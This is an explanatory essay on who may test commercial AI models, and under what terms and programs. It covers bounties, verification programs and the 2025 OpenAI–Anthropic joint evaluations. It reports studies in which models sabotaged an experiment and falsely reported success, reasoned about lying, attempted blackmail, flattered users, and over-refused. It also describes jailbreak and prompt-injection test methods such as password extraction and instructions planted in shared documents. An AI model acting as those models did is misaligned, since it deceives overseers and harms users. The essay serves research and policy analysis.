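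Tests for deception have the same problem. DeepSeek prompted Claude to set out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. A tester who suspects that a model is hiding its motives might do the same. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, against 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. Anthropic therefore has good reason to protect the reasoning, which is also the text these testers most want to read.

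Testers also sometimes change an earlier message in a conversation, keep everything after it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic says that changing earlier context has legitimate uses but is also a common distillation technique. On several recent Claude models, new API accounts can no longer edit the context around the model's reasoning this way, and on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the restriction covers all API accounts. The API returns an error unless the developer opts in to a different way of handling such changes.

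The timing of safety research can also look suspicious. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Safety researchers also hurry to test new models, often within a day. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and a student who opens an account to run a script for one experiment fits that description. Ten students who pay with the same university card and run their scripts overnight would share payment methods and timing, two of the signs that exposed DeepSeek.

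A careful provider could use some differences to tell honest testers from distillers. Honest testers don't need false names or thousands of accounts, and their data is often poor training material, because a refusal benchmark run on a well-guarded model produces mainly refusals. But distillers have learned to pose as researchers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. A student who applies through a research program may therefore face closer checks.

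Testers can be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, and that since September 24, 2026 the company has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that these can include legitimate requests that get no response. At that error rate, a run of fifty thousand requests would lose fewer than fifty, but a tester whose prompts resemble the attacks should expect to lose more.

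### Publishing benchmark results

A tester who isn't training a model may still want to publish a table showing which model leaked the word most often. Database companies have long prevented customers from publishing comparisons like this. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published benchmark results in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a license term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other vendors adopted similar terms. These terms became known as DeWitt clauses.

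Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contains a DeWitt clause, and OpenAI did not add one to its service terms in November 2026. The student can therefore publish the leak rates of Claude and an OpenAI model side by side without either company's approval.

OpenAI's agreement has a publicity clause. Without written permission, neither side may put the other's name or logo on its "websites, media, or marketing materials", or make public statements about their relationship. The restriction on names and logos seems aimed at advertising, and a research paper can name the model without using the company's logo. The restriction on public statements is more troublesome for testers, because announcing that OpenAI suspended an account or refused permission for a study is a public statement about the relationship. Anthropic's commercial terms let the company name its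 customers publicly unless they opt out, but do not forbid customers to talk about Anthropic.

OpenAI's agreement also incorporates a Sharing and Publication Policy, which the student must check before releasing examples. OpenAI does not allow anyone to distribute ChatGPT's spoken replies as standalone audio, and it excludes them from the rights in outputs that it transfers to users. A tester who tricks the voice assistant into saying "marmalade" can report the result, but posting the audio clip would breach the terms.

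## Who can test which models, and with whose permission?

Anthropic lets people jailbreak Claude if the company has agreed beforehand, and Google allows jailbreaking inside its own testing programs. Providers run many programs for outside researchers, but few of these programs permit attacks on a model. Some pay for a researcher's API use without relaxing any rules. Others relax certain filters for approved professionals, who still may not bypass the filters that remain.

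### Credits for researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last a year and work on any of OpenAI's publicly available models. OpenAI suggests red teaming as one of the subjects and especially wants to support people with little money or institutional backing. Applicants must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API, and OpenAI reviews applications every three months.

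OpenAI warns that researchers who receive its credits are "still bound to our Usage Policies". A student could therefore win credits with a proposal to jailbreak a model, then breach the terms by carrying it out. The student could argue that OpenAI consented by approving the proposal, although the warning makes that argument harder. If OpenAI suspends the account by mistake, the student can appeal through OpenAI's help center.

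Anthropic has offered larger grants, though for science rather than testing. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported credits of up to $20,000 a month. Anthropic screens those applications for biosecurity risks, and its decisions are final. Under Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms*, lead researchers at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes, including those in computer science, can apply for free standard seats for a promotional period. Anthropic's commercial terms cover these seats, so labs that use them still accept the ban on building competing products.

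### Invitations and bounties

Some testers work at a provider's request. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers. OpenAI vets applicants, commissions the tests and decides which members to ask. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. An invitation covers the test OpenAI commissioned, but membership may not cover tests that members devise themselves.

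Anthropic has worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It also hires specialists for particular tests. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, it commissioned two organizations to attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards and had Gray Swan, an AI security company, run automated attacks, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

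A bug bounty is open to more people. The company publishes a list of flaws it wants to hear about and pays outsiders who find them. On March 25, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers:

- Text planted by an attacker that takes over someone else's AI agent and makes it do harm or leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time.
- Other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the harm is plausible and material.
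- Replies that reveal proprietary information related to a model's reasoning.
- Ways around OpenAI's account controls, such as its limits on automation and its bans.

OpenAI's bounty excludes general jailbreaks, such as prompts that make ChatGPT swear or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. The bounty does invite reports of leaked reasoning, even though OpenAI's services agreement forbids extracting data in ways the service doesn't permit. A student looking for hidden reasoning therefore has a much stronger case that the testing was allowed if they follow the bounty's rules.

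The bounty also permits testing only on OpenAI's own systems. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and anyone who tests for MCP risks must comply with the terms of any third parties involved. If a student plants an instruction in a shared document to see whether ChatGPT obeys it, the company that hosts the document may forbid the test, and OpenAI can't overrule that company. If the connected tool runs on Claude, the student also has to consider Anthropic's usage policy.

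OpenAI pays testers for jailbreaks in biology. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned an earlier bounty into a continuing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win it, a tester must find a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's predefined biosafety challenge. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, while an ordinary one may work only once. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from the program after July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6, and tells participants about later changes.

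It makes sense to keep secret a working method for getting a model's help with biological weapons. But depending on its wording, the confidentiality agreement might also stop a tester from publishing a harmless failure rate or revealing how long OpenAI took to fix a flaw. Academics should read the agreement before starting the work.

Anthropic runs bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages them for many clients. Some cover the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an earlier round, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a then-unreleased system. That round began with participants from a previous program.

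CyberScoop also examined Anthropic's disclosure policy. Testers may do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists, and may not reveal it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. The limit on testing suits software flaws, which a single demonstration can prove, much better than jailbreak studies, where a student who wants to know how often an attack works has to keep testing after the first success.

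Google opened a bounty for AI flaws in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, asking users to report them through the feedback tools in its products. OpenAI (2025) likewise excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. The companies' reason is partly practical. A security flaw usually has a specific fix, but rewording a blocked jailbreak often produces another that works, so a company that paid for each one would have to keep paying indefinitely.

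### Verification programs

Verification programs serve people whose ordinary work looks dangerous to a filter. A security engineer may need a model to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to prove that a company's server is vulnerable. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets approved users do such work with fewer interruptions, at three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
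- Red Team Access adds authorized attacks and exploit development. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users, and the target for a decision is two weeks, although high demand has caused delays.
- Specialized Access covers critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government.

The program relaxes only Claude's cybersecurity safeguards, and the usage policy still applies in full. An approved engineer can have Claude attack a server whose owner has agreed, but needs separate authorization to jailbreak Claude. The program also wouldn't help a researcher measure Claude's standard filters, because an approved account doesn't have them.

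The Life Sciences Verification Program similarly gives vetted life scientists Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. At launch, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations and planned to add more in the United States and abroad.

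OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply for its Blue level, while the Red level is for approved businesses and enterprises. The difference matters most for new models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore faces the same safeguards on that model as someone without it. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

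OpenAI is more selective in biology, where its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets selected institutions with existing service agreements get more detailed answers on sensitive subjects. The models still refuse requests associated with weapons, and the institutions remain bound by the usage policies.

### Negotiated permission

A researcher whose test fits none of these programs has to ask the provider directly. Anthropic's usage policy mentions prior authorization but doesn't explain how to apply. It gives an email address where users can report harmful outputs. Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports there, but reporting a jailbreak afterward doesn't amount to having permission to try it.

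A useful permission would specify the accounts, the models and the kinds of attack. It would also cover how the researcher may use the outputs, since permission to jailbreak Claude doesn't include permission to train a judge model on its replies. A researcher who needs to publish should also get written permission to do so. With OpenAI, the order form is the best place to set out these permissions.

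| Route | Who can use it | What it permits | Models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research credits | Researchers in supported countries | Ordinary use only | Publicly available models | Welcome, within OpenAI's sharing policy |
| OpenAI red-team network | Vetted applicants | Tests that OpenAI commissions | OpenAI decides | Depends on the engagement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply through the public program | Tests for the listed flaws, not general jailbreaks | OpenAI products | OpenAI wants safety issues reported immediately |
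| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks in biology | GPT-5.6 and any later additions | Subject to a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic bounties | Depends on the bounty | Tests for the flaws listed | Depends on the bounty | Timing agreed with Anthropic |
| Cyber Verification Program | Individuals at the lowest level, organizations at all three | Security work, not jailbreaking Claude | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Allows independent coordinated disclosure |
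| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists, at first in US organizations | Professional research, not jailbreaking Claude | Mythos 5.1 at launch | Depends on the program's terms |
| Daybreak | Individuals for Blue, organizations for Red | Authorized security work | Varies by level | Depends on the tested system's owner and OpenAI's terms |
| Negotiated contract | Anyone the provider agrees to | Whatever the contract allows | Named in the contract | Named in the contract |

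### How different testers fare

University groups can apply to most of these programs, and Anthropic counts universities among the organizations eligible for the Cyber Verification Program. But its guidance on Red Team Access describes companies' in-house teams, testing firms and government teams. An in-house team must show, among other things, that someone with authority over each system approved the test in advance. This is hard for a lab that studies other companies' chatbots, though simple for a bank attacking its own website. Non-disclosure agreements are also a bigger problem for academics than for most testers, because academics need to publish.

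Commercial testing firms find it easier to prove who they are. To qualify for Red Team Access, a firm can show a recognized testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a listed software flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

Testing firms face restrictions because they work for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a firm offers, and the client may not prompt Claude or see its raw output. Under that arrangement, a firm that uses Claude to attack a bank's chatbot can't give the bank the messages Claude wrote. OpenAI's Daybreak excludes work for outside customers, though OpenAI has a separate partner program.

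A hobbyist with a passport can get Anthropic's Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, but using it has become more technical. Anthropic already requires API keys at this level to expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting them. A hobbyist who runs scripts will then have to set up another way for the scripts to log in.

A journalist who asks a company for permission to test its model alerts the company to the story. If the company also has a say in when any flaw becomes public, it can prepare its response first. The journalist can avoid this by testing without permission, but may lose their account.

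Government institutes have had the best access. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the US and UK AI safety institutes tested o1 in 2024, before its release. They measured its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and compared it with two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used other models to grade most of the answers to their questions. OpenAI cooperated with this cross-model evaluation, which measured what o1 could do more than how well its safeguards resisted attack.

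The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release and published a summary afterward, though the UK institute kept its biology results private. The two institutes had the best access of any testers, but they still depended on OpenAI's schedule and had only a limited time with the model. NIST called the findings preliminary.

### Excluded countries and owners

Some people can't get permission because they can't get an account. Anthropic forbids access that violates its Supported Regions Policy and forbids customers to give others such access, so a professor in Boston may not lend an API key to a co-author in Beijing. It is less clear whether the professor may run prompts that the co-author wrote and send back the replies. The co-author doesn't use the service directly, but Anthropic could call this "facilitating" access, particularly if it happens every day. Sending the co-author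 a finished dataset is easier to defend.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the owned company operates. A safety researcher in Singapore can therefore lose access because of who owns their employer, whatever they plan to test. Anthropic argued that such owners could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. That is a serious concern about a company's access to a powerful model, but it applies less obviously to a test of fifty harmless prompts.

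Governments can also restrict access to models. HLTH (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had restored access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after temporary restrictions under US export controls. Such restrictions can interrupt a study even if the researcher has Anthropic's written permission.

### What open-weight models change

When researchers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can refuse them access, suspend them or watch their prompts. Another laboratory can repeat the study three years later with the same file, whereas a provider may have withdrawn a closed model by then. Researchers can also read all the text the model produces, including its reasoning, and change its parameters to see which ones affect its refusals.

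What testers may do with a downloadable model depends on its license. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose, and DeepSeek expressly allowed distillation. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license, so a group can jailbreak those models without asking OpenAI.

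Other licenses look more like the terms for a closed service. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 forbids people to intentionally circumvent the model's safety measures, even when it runs on a researcher's own computer. Meta also withheld the license for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. xAI's license for Grok 2 forbids using the model's outputs to train other general-purpose models. Developers can't easily see what happens on a private machine, so they are much less likely to discover a breach, but a university may still refuse to let its staff violate a license.

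Open-weight models can only partly replace closed ones as targets. A company that sells a closed model usually adds classifiers, account checks and hidden instructions to it, and an attack on downloaded weights doesn't test any of these. Jailbreaks sometimes carry over from open-weight models to closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of text on open-weight models that also broke the safeguards of ChatGPT and other closed systems, but they had to send the strings to those systems to find out whether they worked.

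Open-weight models are a better choice for attackers and judges because no provider's terms on attacking other platforms apply to them. Using one also removes the main doubt about whether training a judge is permitted, if the license allows training and the data contains no closed model's outputs.

### One study, five models

Suppose a university group in Boston wants to compare Claude, an OpenAI model, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek's R1 by trying to jailbreak each one into writing a phishing email to customers of an invented bank. An OpenAI model writes the jailbreaks, and Gemini judges the replies. The group runs R1 on its own machines, reaches the others through their APIs, and wants to publish all the transcripts.

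| Step | Permission the group needs | Can it go ahead without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the four accounts | None, if its location and ownership qualify | Yes |
| Have the OpenAI model write jailbreaks | OpenAI's, if the group has to trick the model into helping | Doubtful |
| Attack R1 | None under the MIT license | Yes |
| Attack Claude | Anthropic's prior authorization | No |
| Attack the OpenAI model | A written exception from OpenAI | No, if any jailbreak might work |
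| Attack Gemini | Google's, through a testing program or an exception | No |
| Attack Grok | SpaceXSI's, if its Acceptable Use Policy forbids the attack | Only if that policy allows it |
| Have Gemini score the replies | None for scoring alone | Probably |
| Publish the transcripts | OpenAI's sharing rules, plus any conditions the other providers set | Only in part |

The group may break OpenAI's terms before it attacks anything, because OpenAI forbids customers to use its services to violate third parties' rights, and the group is preparing attacks that Anthropic and Google haven't agreed to. The attack on Claude is the first step that clearly lacks permission. Anthropic might also object to the phishing emails themselves, because its policy separately forbids generating content for phishing. The group could reply that an unsent email isn't part of any fraud, but it would do better to have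 Anthropic's authorization mention the emails as well as the jailbreaks.

If the group asks every provider for permission in advance, OpenAI's will probably be the hardest to get. Receiving OpenAI's research credits doesn't change the rules researchers must follow, its public bounty excludes general jailbreaks, and its private bounty covers biology. So the group would need an invitation or a negotiated exception. For Grok, xAI's Acceptable Use Policy of January 2025 made an exception for people who were on an official red team or had the company's approval. The group would need to check whether the current policy still does.

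Using Gemini as a judge seems safe if it only records which attacks succeeded. It is riskier if the group sends Gemini's scores back to the attacker model to improve the next attempt, because Gemini would then be producing content that helps get around safety filters. Google forbids this unless it makes an exception.

OpenAI's policies matter for publishing every part of the study, because its model wrote all the prompts, including those sent to R1. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications, including those about weaknesses in its models, and asks researchers to report safety issues immediately. But for social media posts, it tells people to review every output by hand, label it as AI-generated and not share anything that violates the content policy. It is unclear whether those rules cover a research dataset. If they do, and the group made a thousand attempts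 on each model, someone would have to read 5,000 transcripts, which would take about 83 hours at a minute each. The group might also have to remove the successful phishing emails, which are the results other researchers most want to check.

Using an open-weight model as attacker and judge would remove the doubts about the OpenAI model's jailbreaks and Gemini's scores, and most of the problems with publishing the prompts. The group would still need permission from the owners of the closed targets, since it can't compare Claude with Gemini without testing both. If every provider refused, the group could publish a study of R1 alone.

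### Do providers choose their own examiners?

Critics object that a company can shape the results by choosing who tests its models. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-team network and the tests, and its non-disclosure agreement for the biology bounty lets it decide some of what the public may learn. Testers who hope for another invitation also have a reason not to embarrass the company. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Redteaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* argued that outsiders can't tell real safety work from "sophisticated accountability theater" without knowing which risks a company decides to fix and whether the findings change anything.

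Invited testers sometimes publish unflattering results. The UK institute found that o1 solved 36 percent of one set of beginner-level cybersecurity tasks, while the best older model in the comparison solved 46 percent. But this is weak evidence about how freely a paid contractor could report that a company's safeguards don't work, because a government institute doesn't depend on OpenAI for its income and low scores on hacking tasks are not very embarrassing.

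The companies reply that dangerous capabilities call for vetting. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the company's models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or days. The same ability helps a defender find flaws and an attacker exploit them. Anthropic makes a similar case for biology in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which says the company kept Fable 5 from answering requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, even though this made the model unusable for professional biology research. When Anthropic lets users work without certain classifiers, it checks whether their organization is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how well they protect information.

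This is a good argument for vetting people who want a model to design toxins or attack a power grid. A universal jailbreak in biology would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a company would be reckless to give strangers unfiltered access to find one. The argument is much weaker for the phishing study, where the worst output is an email like those criminals already write.

The company under test does not have to vet the testers itself. Anthropic already relies on evidence from others, such as government IDs, business registers and professional accreditations, and it shares the review of its most sensitive applicants with the US government. An independent body with no interest in the test results could check the same documents and decide who is fit to test.

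## Can one developer test a rival's model?

Other AI companies have the staff, computing power and test suites to examine a model closely, but they are also the customers that competitive-use clauses target. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested Claude with Anthropic's agreement. Within weeks, OpenAI lost general access to Claude over an alleged breach of Anthropic's terms.

### The joint tests

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four models.

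OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude through the public API. Their agreement mattered because the tests included jailbreaks, which both companies' terms otherwise forbid. A university group could have written the same prompts but would have faced the full safeguards.

One of OpenAI's tests was almost the same as the code-word game. OpenAI hid a password, in one case "PLANETARY", in the model's instructions and asked for an acrostic poem that spelled it out. Other tests covered jailbreaks, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and scheming, which includes lying about work or secretly underperforming.

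| Test | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Tried to extract a hidden password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Math tutor | Told the model to guide a student without giving the answer, then pressed it for the answer | o3 and o4-mini did very well; Sonnet 4 without reasoning easily beat Opus 4 with reasoning |
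| Facts about people | Asked for biographical details, with no web access | Claude models rarely invented facts but often refused; o3 gave over twice as many fully correct answers |
| Scheming | Ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in the hallucination tests. On a second set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Claude made fewer errors there mainly because it answered fewer questions.

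OpenAI's automatic grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the jailbreak tests, but OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 passed by refusing bluntly, but the grader failed Opus 4 for listing lawful ways to screen applicants.

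Both Claude models resisted many older jailbreaks but were vulnerable to harmful requests framed as questions about the past. For example, they answered when OpenAI asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked historically. o3 and o4-mini resisted that question, although o4-mini answered a similar one about cheating a restaurant inspection.

Anthropic relied more on automation. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, describes Claude-based agents that held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Anthropic's researchers also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

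o3 came out better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. o3 wrongly refused in about 4 percent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. Every model sometimes flattered users, and every model would attempt blackmail when the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

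The o4-mini results are a good argument for letting a rival run tests. The model mostly resisted jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests, yet it was among the models most likely to help with misuse in Anthropic's. These results are compatible because the companies used different methods and Anthropic sometimes gave the models permissive instructions. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's jailbreak results would have judged o4-mini too favorably.

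### What the companies said about the limits

OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. Against Claude, OpenAI replayed some prompts from people who had attacked OpenAI's models. Those prompts could miss weaknesses that only Claude has.

OpenAI also left out the developer message, which gives its models extra instructions and had no equivalent in Claude. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the tutor test. Leaving it out made the comparison more direct but tested OpenAI's models without a defense that customers can use.

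Anthropic used Claude to summarize and score much of the material, which could have biased the results. Its text-based setup also conflicted with OpenAI's advice on using the API and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests depended on prefill, which lets the tester write the start of the model's reply, and OpenAI's API did not offer this to outsiders.

Both companies warned that the scenarios were artificial. The tests were deliberately difficult, so their figures are poor estimates of how often ordinary users would see the same behavior.

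### Why OpenAI lost access to Claude

On August 1, before the companies had published any of this, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told *WIRED* that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", which forbid using Claude to build a competing product.

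*WIRED* also reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to OpenAI's internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and safety subjects such as child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

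Anthropic said it would keep allowing API access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, which it too described as standard practice. Crouse took this as a promise to OpenAI specifically, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify.

The companies accepted the same principle but disagreed about what OpenAI had done. Nulty objected to OpenAI's staff using a programming tool, and Wong defended comparisons between models. Both could have been right. An engineer who uses Claude Code to repair GPT-5's training software is building a competitor, but giving the same broken program to Claude Code and GPT-5 is a comparison. The public statements don't show how much of each kind of work OpenAI's engineers did.

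There is no good evidence that the joint tests led to the withdrawal. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that both companies called the two events unrelated. Anthropic's stated complaint was about coding tools, and the companies still published their results together on August 27. OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers in its report. Techzine wrote that Anthropic had revoked the special access it granted for the tests, but Crouse and The Decoder describe a general block on OpenAI's API access. It is unclear whether any of the safety prompts that *WIRED* described were part of the joint tests.

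Anthropic had shown earlier that summer that a customer's ties to OpenAI could be enough for it to lose access. In June, Anthropic withdrew most Claude access from Windsurf, a coding-tool company, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited a shortage of computing capacity, but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", a reason that concerned Windsurf's possible owner rather than how Windsurf used Claude.

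### When does a comparison become competition?

Suppose the Google engineers who played the code-word game found that Claude leaked the word in two games out of fifty and Gemini in nine. If Google publishes both numbers, it has evaluated the models. If it orders the Gemini team to cut Gemini's leaks to two before the next release, it is using the same result as a product target. If the team then studies how Claude refused and writes similar refusals to train Gemini, Google is developing a competing model with Claude's help. Training Gemini directly on Claude's replies would clearly break Anthropic's terms.

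Anthropic would see the same fifty games whatever Google's purpose was, so it would have to guess. Anthropic sells a product that competes with Gemini, which gives it a reason to suspect the worst.

Even the authorized tests of 2025 had both safety and commercial value, because a model that invents fewer facts is safer and easier to sell. On hallucination, OpenAI found it "valuable to study how both labs approach this ongoing research challenge", and then described the improvements in GPT-5.

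In the scheming tests, OpenAI examined Claude's written reasoning closely. It found that o3's reasoning usually included explicit plans to lie, while Opus 4's often lacked such language even when the model deceived. This matters for safety because people who monitor a model's reasoning could miss the deception. But a rival could also learn from the reasoning how Claude approaches a task, and Anthropic now guards that text closely.

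Calling a comparison a safety study doesn't prove that it is one, since a distiller could use the same label. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's decision was driven by competition in programming, where Claude Code led and OpenAI reportedly wanted GPT-5 to overtake its rivals. The timing is consistent with both a fear of copying and a wish to make a rival's launch harder.

The parties could avoid some of this argument by agreeing in advance on how the testing is done. The rival's evaluation team could agree to use a separate account, keep that account away from the programmers who build the rival's model, delete the replies after scoring them and publish the results. An outsider could check most of these conditions more easily than an engineer's intent. Anthropic's clause already allows competing uses that the company has "expressly approved".

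### What happened in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to formalize mutual testing, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarized the terms that the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier in the year. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data.

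The ban on keeping data would have dealt with copying without requiring anyone to judge the tester's motives, but engineers could still have remembered what they learned. Because the deal excluded unreleased models, a tester could have found a flaw only after the public was exposed to it.

Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a report that the two companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage, without signing, for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible reasons, which are plausible but speculative. Each company would have shown its main competitor where its models fail, and given that competitor outputs it could use for distillation.

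Liability may also have worried the lawyers. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, argued that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A written warning would help injured people prove that the company knew about the danger. This makes the test more useful to the public but gives the company a reason to avoid it. Ehsan concludes that such testing will probably have to be compulsory, since a company that volunteers creates a record that its competitors don't have.

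Broader talks on safety continued. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with both rivals. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the contacts had lasted several weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for a special antitrust exemption, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). If OpenAI is right, competition law does not prevent joint safety work.

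The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies also planned a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could write common rules for testing, but the plan does not permit any company to attack another's models.

As far as public reports show, no companies have repeated the 2025 mutual exercise or extended it to Google, xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer, and no standing agreement exists. One-sided testing has continued and covers more companies. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Hughes works at Anthropic, Lynch did the research in Anthropic's fellowship program, and another author works at the UK government's AI institute.

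In one simulation, an AI agent works on an experiment at an AI company after objecting to it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, so the experiment had no effect, and then reported success. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though many did so openly, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

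Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because 20 runs per model are too few and the team refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, which makes its behavior in real work harder to predict.

Studies like this fit the usage terms better than jailbreak studies do. Nobody told Gemini to sabotage anything, so the researchers had no safeguard to bypass, although Google could argue that such an elaborate scenario counts as the "adversarial prompting" its general terms forbid. The study also used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the transcripts. Using it to count sabotage is evaluation, but if Anthropic used those classifications to retrain Claude, it would come close to using OpenAI's output to develop a competing model, and OpenAI could make much the same complaint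 that Anthropic made in 2025.

### How independent is a rival?

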